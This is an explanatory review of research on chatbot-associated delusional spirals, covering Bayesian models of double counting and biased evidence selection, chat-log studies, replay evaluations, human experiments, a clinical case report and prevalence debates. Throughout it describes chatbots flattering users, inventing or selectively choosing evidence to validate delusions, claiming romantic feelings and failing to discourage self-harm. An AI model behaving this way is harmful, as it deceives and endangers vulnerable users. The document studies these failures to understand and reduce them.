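In an invented example, a user starts with even odds that a neighbour is following him, then notices the neighbour's car in unexpected places. If these sightings favour the belief by 2:1, he should be 67% sure. The chatbot knows nothing about the neighbour, but its next five replies restate the sightings as grounds for concern, and the user counts each reply as new, equally strong evidence. In base-2 log-odds the total is 1 + 5 = 6, so the odds are 64:1 and the user is 98.5% sure. Nobody has measured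 a real user doing this.

The result depends heavily on trust. If the user expects the chatbot to be right nine times in ten, each restatement multiplies the odds by about 1.7, and the final odds are 31:1 (97%). At six times in ten, each restatement multiplies the odds by only 1.14, and the final odds are 3.9:1 (80%). The result also depends on what the chatbot returns. If each reply reflects the user's current belief instead of the original sightings, a fully trusting user's log-odds double every time, and after five replies the odds exceed four billion to one. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) uses differential equations to reach a related conclusion, that past a critical threshold, sycophantic feedback systematically amplifies the user's starting view.

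This comparison is an analogy, and no published work appears to apply the Jardri–Denève model to chatbots. Bouttier and colleagues mention chatbots only among the factors they left out, as a way for fake news to spread faster. The closest link that mentions circular inference by name is in *Folie à deux as a cusp catastrophe in coupled active inference*, which calls circular inference "vertical" because it runs up and down one brain, and calls its own loop between two people "horizontal". In that model, isolation is a large part of the problem because, when little information arrives from elsewhere, the partner becomes the most reliable source available, and even sensible updating pulls the two beliefs together. The paper lists conversations between isolated users and AI systems as a testable extension.

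### Where the comparison strains

The 2013 model places the fault in the brain's inhibition. In the example of the neighbour, the user's brain may be working normally. The user is mistaken about where the support comes from, as anyone would be if one person sent them five letters under five different names. So a spiral with a chatbot is not evidence of loops in the user's brain. The experiments on patients also provide no evidence that chats produce spirals.

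The direction of the loop is harder to settle because it depends on what counts as evidence in a chat. When a user's belief comes back as support for itself, the loop looks descending, but Jardri and colleagues found that delusions went with the ascending loop. If the user starts with a hunch about the neighbour and the chatbot presents it as a reasonable conclusion, a prior has come back as evidence, and the loop is descending. If the user starts by reporting the car and the chatbot turns it into an established pattern, the user will expect to see the car tomorrow. The loop is then ascending, because evidence has come back as a prior. Most messages probably mix the two, since people tend to give a conclusion along with their grounds for it.

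One could also treat the words on the screen as the sensory evidence, like the pictures of lakes in the Fisher task. An ascending loop in the user's brain would then over-count each reply as it arrived, in addition to any over-counting caused by repetition in the conversation. This interpretation fits the patient data best, but it requires two faults, one in the brain and one in the chat.

In the marble task, patients gave other people's guesses too little weight, and Simonsen and colleagues found that they also under-counted those guesses, by 0.23 in the model's units (95% interval 0.06 to 0.35). Both tendencies were stronger in patients with more severe symptoms. If a chatbot's reply works like a stranger's guess, it should move these patients less than it moves other people, even though people who already over-count might seem the most exposed to such a chatbot.

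But the strangers in that task had their own marbles and never answered the participant. When a chatbot retells a patient's own experience, the patient might count it as more of that experience, which is what patients over-counted in the task. Distrust of other people could also remove a safeguard, since *Taking others into account* suggests that some patients may fail to use corrections from those around them. And schizophrenia may be the wrong comparison. Morrin and colleagues note that hallucinations and disorganised thought have been uncommon in the chatbot cases described so far.

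The most serious difficulty is that chatbots do more than repeat what users say. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 36.3% of chatbot messages summarised what the user had said, but 37.5% credited the user with some grand significance. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that the strongest influence sustaining delusional content was the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies, but the two-node model has no link from a node to itself. An account based purely on double counting also cannot explain the effect of a chatbot that supplies new and even accurate facts that all support the same conclusion.

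### The rival account: biased selection

Chandra and colleagues built a model that needs no repetition. A user is unsure whether vaccines are safe, and in the simulated world they are. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, "safe" or "dangerous", with a probability equal to their current belief in it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
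3. The chatbot chooses one claim to report.
4. The user updates by Bayes' theorem, assuming that the chatbot chose at random and reported truthfully.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the chance that this assumption is false in any given round. In a sycophantic round, the chatbot reports whatever will most raise the user's confidence in the opinion just voiced, and it may make the claim up. It has no goal of persuading the user either way. But if the user happens to say "dangerous", a validating reply raises that belief from 50% to 60%. The user is then more likely to say it again and have it validated again. Each reply changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so a user reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood once supporting replies outnumber opposing ones by twelve. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral.

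The simulations covered 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven values of π. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot (π = 0) but significantly more common at π = 0.1. At π = 1, half of all users spiralled, because the replies contained no information about the world and the first opinion voiced decided the outcome. A comparison chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled some users, but fewer at every value of π above zero.

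They estimate π at 50% to 70% for real chatbots, based on a 2025 benchmark. That range is probably too high for a model in which sycophancy means saying whatever validates the user most. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites the same benchmark for sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but the chatbots abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7%.

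Chandra and colleagues tested a chatbot that could not make things up but still chose which true piece of evidence to report. Spirals became less common but still increased with π. In the model's settings, a headline picked at random supports the false answer 40% of the time, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of two headlines does. A fully sycophantic chatbot can therefore back up a mistaken user with a true fact in most rounds. The same settings imply that once a user's belief in the truth falls below about 29%, true facts chosen this way will on average push it lower.

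The other fix is to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues told the simulated user the chatbot's whole strategy except the value of π, which the user had to infer from the replies along with the truth about vaccines. Spirals became much rarer but stayed above the baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher rates, the user easily detected the flattery and disregarded the replies. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is more dangerous to this user because it is informative often enough to keep some credibility. When the researchers combined both fixes, the risk still rose with π. The truthful chatbot caused more spirals in a forewarned user than the one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect than inventions.

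The effect is much larger for unwarned users than for users with a correct model of the chatbot, a difference that the phrase "ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title tends to obscure. Unwarned users calculate perfectly but from a false assumption about the chatbot, which is how half of them can end up deluded. If users with a correct model start at even odds, the laws of probability limit how often they can become 99% sure of a falsehood to about 1% of conversations, averaged over the values of π they thought possible. Chandra and colleagues reply, fairly, that small rates matter when so many people use chatbots, and quote OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

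### What each mechanism implies for a remedy

Double counting means counting the same piece of evidence several times, whereas in biased selection the user counts each piece once but doesn't allow for how the chatbot chose it. Biased selection becomes double counting in the extreme case where a chatbot invents support for whatever the user says. Its reply then adds no information beyond the user's own opinion, so a user who treats the reply as evidence counts that opinion again. Batista and Griffiths call the user's update "circular" for this reason, though they don't connect it to the theory of psychosis. In their model, a chatbot generates examples that would be likely if the user's hypothesis were true. The average belief across many users doesn't change, but each user grows more certain of the hypothesis they started with.

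If the problem is double counting, the remedy is to keep track of where information came from. A chatbot could separate what the user told it from what it is adding, and say when it is adding nothing. Users can check whether a chatbot is echoing them by asking the same question from the opposite side. In Batista and Griffiths's example, a user who asks whether films are getting longer is likely to hear agreement, and so is a user who asks whether they are getting shorter. A reply that would have agreed with either view has a likelihood ratio of 1:1, so it is not evidence for either, however well it is written. But tracking sources would do little against biased selection, since a chatbot can mislead through its choice of facts even when each one is new, true and properly attributed.

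Correcting biased selection means changing how the chatbot chooses its evidence, and Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 participants. The participants tried to work out a rule behind sets of three numbers, beginning with 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence, and between rounds a chatbot (GPT-5.1) gave them another example.

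| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a fixed random list | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The examples were valid instances of the rule, so participants were in much the same position as a user of the truthful but sycophantic chatbot. Those who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the chatbot without special instructions. The task was abstract and had low stakes. The drop in confidence is also less certain than the difference in how often participants found the rule, because 16% of the random group never gave a final confidence rating.

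In the third row of the table, a chatbot designed to contradict people helped only about half as many as the random list did. Its examples still depended on the participant's guess, but in the opposite direction. Bouttier and colleagues similarly recommend making incoming messages in social networks independent of outgoing ones. Under either theory, a chatbot that argues with its users by default would be a poor substitute for one whose evidence doesn't depend on what they think.

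Lower trust would reduce both problems, but users would also learn less from the chatbot. In the simulations of Chandra and colleagues, forewarned users facing a highly sycophantic chatbot mostly stayed near 50%, so they avoided the delusion but learned almost nothing about vaccines. Developers face a similar trade-off in training. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), giving in to a user and accepting a valid correction rely on partly overlapping components inside a language model, so training that suppresses the first may weaken the second. The paper calls a method that separates the two "an open goal".

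## What chat logs, experiments and case reports show

The double counting and biased selection accounts both rely on equations and simulated users. The closest anyone has come to measuring a loop in real conversations is *The Dynamics of Delusion*, a statistical study of 390,447 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had delusions while using them. A language model flagged each message whose writer, human or chatbot, appeared to believe something impossible or highly implausible. It flagged 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots'.

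### Four paths of influence

A delusional message can make later ones more likely along four paths: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, from the user to their own later messages, and from the chatbot to its own. For the user's next message, the model reads:

log-odds = baseline + β₁·z₁ + β₂·z₂

Here z₁ is a tally of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages and z₂ a tally of the user's own. Each new delusional message adds 1 to its tally, and each tally shrinks by a fixed proportion every turn. The coefficient β sets how strongly a tally pushes the next message towards delusion. The half-life is the number of turns a tally takes to halve, which determines how long its influence lasts. A second equation of the same form predicts the chatbot's messages. Because the model estimates strength and persistence separately, it can distinguish a strong influence that fades quickly from a weak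 one that lasts.

| Path | Coefficient β | Half-life (turns) | One message multiplies the next turn's odds by | Average push (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 3.5 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.7 | 0.38 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 2.1 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 2.6 | 1.09 |

These are natural log-odds, where one unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The tally shrinks once before it first takes effect, so the 5.68 multiplies the odds that the chatbot's next reply is delusional by only about 3.5. For an average participant, one delusional message from the user raises the chance of a delusional reply from about 7% to 21%. One from the chatbot raises the chance that the user's next message is delusional from about 5% to 8%. The chatbot's influence on the user lasts longer than the user's influence on the chatbot, but by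 the third turn it raises the odds by only about 10%.

The chatbot's influence on itself is the strongest over a long conversation because the effect of each message fades slowly enough for successive effects to add up. On these estimates, a chatbot that has endorsed delusions in a long unbroken run of messages will do so again about 80% of the time, even if the user has stopped expressing them. If only the user has sent a long run of delusional messages, the chatbot will endorse delusions about 28% of the time.

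Removing the path from chatbot to user made the model fit significantly worse (χ² = 2,988, with 3 degrees of freedom). This is evidence that chatbots do more than echo delusions that would have run the same course anyway. But with about 181,000 user messages, even a slight influence would be statistically significant, so the modest size of the estimate is more informative than the p-value. The log-odds in this analysis describe whether a message endorses a delusion, not how confident the user is in it, and they can't show whether anyone counted the same evidence twice.

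### What the order of messages can't settle

The study relies on Granger causality. The chatbot "Granger-causes" the user's delusional messages if the chatbot's and user's past messages together predict them better than the user's past messages alone. But an early sign of a delusion can also predict it without causing it. If a user grows manic over a sleepless night and drops hints, the chatbot may spell them out before the user does. The chatbot's delusional message would then predict the user's, even though the mania would have produced the user's message anyway. Similarly, a conversation that stays on one topic would look like self-influence.

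The labels may add to the problem. The language model was given the three preceding messages along with each one it labelled, so a delusional reply could have affected the label on the user's next message. For about a third of the user messages the model labelled delusional, most human raters disagreed.

The participants came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel harmed by chatbots, and through media contacts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, which describes essentially the same collection, adds that the researchers left out logs with no evidence of delusions, so there is no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. More than 80% of the chatbot messages showed markers of sycophancy, but this figure is hard to interpret because nobody applied the same labels to ordinary chats.

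Trying to make people delusional in an experiment would be unethical, but researchers can test each half of the loop separately by varying what the chatbot or the person receives.

### Replaying the conversations to other chatbots

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, tested how chatbots reply to users, using 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, from 18 users in this collection. At each user message, they gave a different chatbot the real conversation up to that point and let it reply. Another language model then checked the reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming romantic feelings.

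The original replies were delusional 86.2% of the time, and every model tested had a lower rate. But the researchers had chosen these parts of the logs because the chatbot behaved badly in them, so some improvement was to be expected. A fairer baseline is the 50.3% rate for GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, when it answered the same messages again. Some later models did no better than that. The rate was 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% for the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20, but 15.6% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% in the original logs.

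Newer or larger models were not reliably safer. Claude Opus 4.7 encouraged a personal relationship in 27.0% of replies, about twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. These scores are for the chatbots of mid-2026, and all the leading developers had released newer models by the end of the year.

When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the history, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm in a suicidal user rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. An extra 100 messages raised delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers adjusted for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. This suggests that the chatbot's consistency with its own replies does not fully explain the increase. Because the researchers controlled the length of the history, these results are better evidence of cause than the order of messages in a log.

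The test can make a chatbot look worse or better than it would in a real conversation. The chatbot always continues from someone else's transcript, so a model that would have steered the conversation elsewhere at the start can't do so. The user's messages are also fixed, so a bad reply can't make the user's next message worse.

### Experiments on people

The experiments most relevant to the user's half of the loop are in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), in which 3,285 people had short conversations with chatbots, mostly about political topics. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to validate participants' views on gun control, told it to question those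 views, or gave it no particular instructions. A control group discussed cats and dogs.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. A questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity, which the researchers had not expected. These are small shifts in ordinary opinions after one brief chat. They show that validation can make people's views more extreme and more certain, as the loop requires, but not that it can make people delusional.

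The third experiment tested the effects of validation and facts separately. Chatbots that offered facts made attitudes more extreme when they agreed with the user than when they disagreed. When chatbots offered no facts, agreeing and disagreeing had similar effects on extremity. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A chatbot that agrees without offering facts does little more than repeat the user's view, so for political attitudes this result supports biased selection over double counting. Repetition might still matter more over weeks of conversation than in a few minutes.

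Participants also saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Chandra and colleagues built roughly the same mistake into their unwarned user, who assumed the chatbot chose its evidence at random.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for people's own conflicts. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single exchange with a sycophantic chatbot made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. Participants still trusted and preferred the sycophantic version.

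Bias can also grow without flattery. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time. People's answers were inconsistent, so favouring the more common answer improved the network's predictions. New participants then judged each group of faces before seeing the network's answer. Their rate of "more sad" answers rose from about 50% to 61% by the last block of trials. When other people took the network's place, the bias did not grow.

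The feedback loop in this experiment ran through separate groups of people, so nobody saw their own bias come back. The network also did not adapt to each participant. The experiment shows that people can absorb a machine's bias and apply it to new cases, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a chatbot responds to one user's beliefs.

### Both halves at once, in simulation

Dohnány and colleagues simulated both sides of the loop by replacing the person with a second chatbot. They call the cycle of suspicion and validation "bidirectional belief amplification". In 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each, one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user whose team hadn't invited them to lunch. A second copy played the chatbot, and a third rated how paranoid each message was on a scale from 1 to 10.

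In simulated conversations between two language models, one acting as the user and the other as the chatbot, more paranoia in one side's message predicted more in the other side's next message. The coefficient was 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user, after the researchers controlled for each side's own previous level. No humans took part, and the simulation used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers also assigned the chatbot one of six personas, some of which reinforced paranoia, so part of the amplification came from the instructions. The simulation shows that such a loop can run between two language models, and the researchers present it as groundwork for controlled tests with people.

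In their review, Augustin and colleagues propose an "amplification spiral" in which three chatbot behaviors together could turn a private suspicion into a detailed shared story. Chatbots tend to agree with the user (sycophancy), copy the user's wording and style (linguistic alignment), and produce endless material fitted to one person's history and ideas (hyperpersonalized generation). In one case from press reports, a man asked ChatGPT to search a restaurant receipt for hidden messages, and it purported to find references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend and intelligence agencies. The chatbot added new "evidence" for his suspicion instead of only repeating it.

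Chen and colleagues, also cited in the review, analysed 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o. The chatbot adapted to the user's language almost at once, while users drifted gradually towards the chatbot's. This resembles the fast and slow paths in the delusional logs, although it concerns style, not belief. The spiral is still a hypothesis, and nobody has shown that closer alignment makes delusions more likely.

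### A woman looking for her brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first clinical reports of such a case. Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional, had no history of psychosis or mania and understood how language models work. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier.

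After a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call, she began using GPT-4o for mundane tasks and also asked it whether her brother had left an AI version of himself for her to find. During another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot more details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but it also listed traces of his life online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

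Hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganised, believing that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. The delusions resolved with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and antidepressant. She went back to ChatGPT, which now ran on GPT-5, and found it "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep during air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. She also believed ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She returned to hospital for three days.

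Pierre and colleagues read the chat logs from the first episode and concluded that the chatbot had clearly helped the delusion to form. The second episode arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, so its role may have been more coincidental. Both times, the patient had lost sleep and was taking a prescription stimulant, and she described herself as prone to magical thinking. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist who was not involved in the case, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

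The case also only partly fits a loop of repeated evidence. Ms. A supplied the question and many details, and the chatbot repeated some of her hopes back to her as real possibilities. But the chatbot introduced the supposed tools for digital resurrection itself, and its early warnings did not stop her.

### How common it is

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *An Echo Chamber of One* that this is about 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. OpenAI has not had its estimate validated externally.

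The estimate includes people with psychotic illnesses whether ChatGPT made them worse, helped them or had no effect, so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT causes harm. Rare conditions are also hard to count by automated screening. If a screen wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, it would produce 400,000 false alarms a week. The estimate could miss people whose delusions never appear in their chats. To measure harm, researchers would need to follow similar people who do and don't use chatbots heavily and compare the two groups over time.

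Sharma and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found a severe potential for "reality distortion" in fewer than one in a thousand. Augustin and colleagues describe the severe forms as the AI confirming delusions. The rate covers what happened in the conversations, not whether anyone's beliefs changed or anyone became ill. It also counts conversations instead of people. The 19 users in the delusional logs averaged about 250 conversations each (4,761 in total), so a low rate per conversation could hide a higher rate per person. But a few heavy users could also account for many of the severe conversations.

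### Cause, amplifier or theme

People disagree about cause partly because they treat a chatbot's different roles as one. Flathers and colleagues call a chatbot a catalyst if new symptoms emerge in someone previously healthy, an amplifier if it worsens an existing illness, a coauthor if it helps write a harmful story, and an object if the delusion is about the chatbot itself. Augustin and colleagues adopt this scheme. A chatbot can have several roles in one case. For example, ChatGPT was a coauthor in Ms. A's first episode and an object of her delusions in both episodes.

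Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, doubt that chatbots are a primary cause. Delusions have long featured the technology of their day. In 1810, a patient named James Tilly Matthews believed that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. Nielsen and Osler argue that if chatbots could cause psychosis by themselves, clinics should be seeing far more cases, given how many people use them. This is a good argument against a large effect on the average user, but a weaker one against a small increase in risk, or a large increase confined to a few vulnerable people, because clinics could easily miss either. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that the existing cases can't settle the matter, since dramatic ones are more likely to reach journalists and there are no good figures on heavy users who come to no apparent harm.

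The word "psychosis" is also disputed. Nielsen and Osler object that it groups together conditions that may need different treatment. They criticise a 2025 definition by Au Yeung and others that covered any adverse psychological symptoms after intense chatbot use, which would include worsening anxiety. They also worry that people with an unusual attachment to a chatbot will avoid seeking help because they fear the label. Au Yeung and colleagues argue that a recognised name could help doctors identify cases and regulators track them. They now prefer "AI-associated psychosis", which doesn't assert a cause, and leave open whether it should become a diagnosis.

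Nielsen and Osler argue that long conversations with a chatbot may change how users experience the world before they change any particular belief. This is another objection to almost all the research above, which treats the problem as one of false beliefs. Other people normally anchor our sense of what is real, because they have their own view of the world we share and sometimes resist ours. A chatbot can feel like another person while offering little resistance. Users may then settle into a private reality while feeling that they still share one with someone, which Nielsen and Osler call "existential drift".

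Existential drift is a philosophical proposal that would be hard to test by labelling chat messages. Researchers would have to ask people how their sense of other people and of ordinary life had changed. Circular inference tracks the odds of a single claim, so if the proposal is right, the model could correctly predict someone's confidence and still leave out much of what had happened to them.
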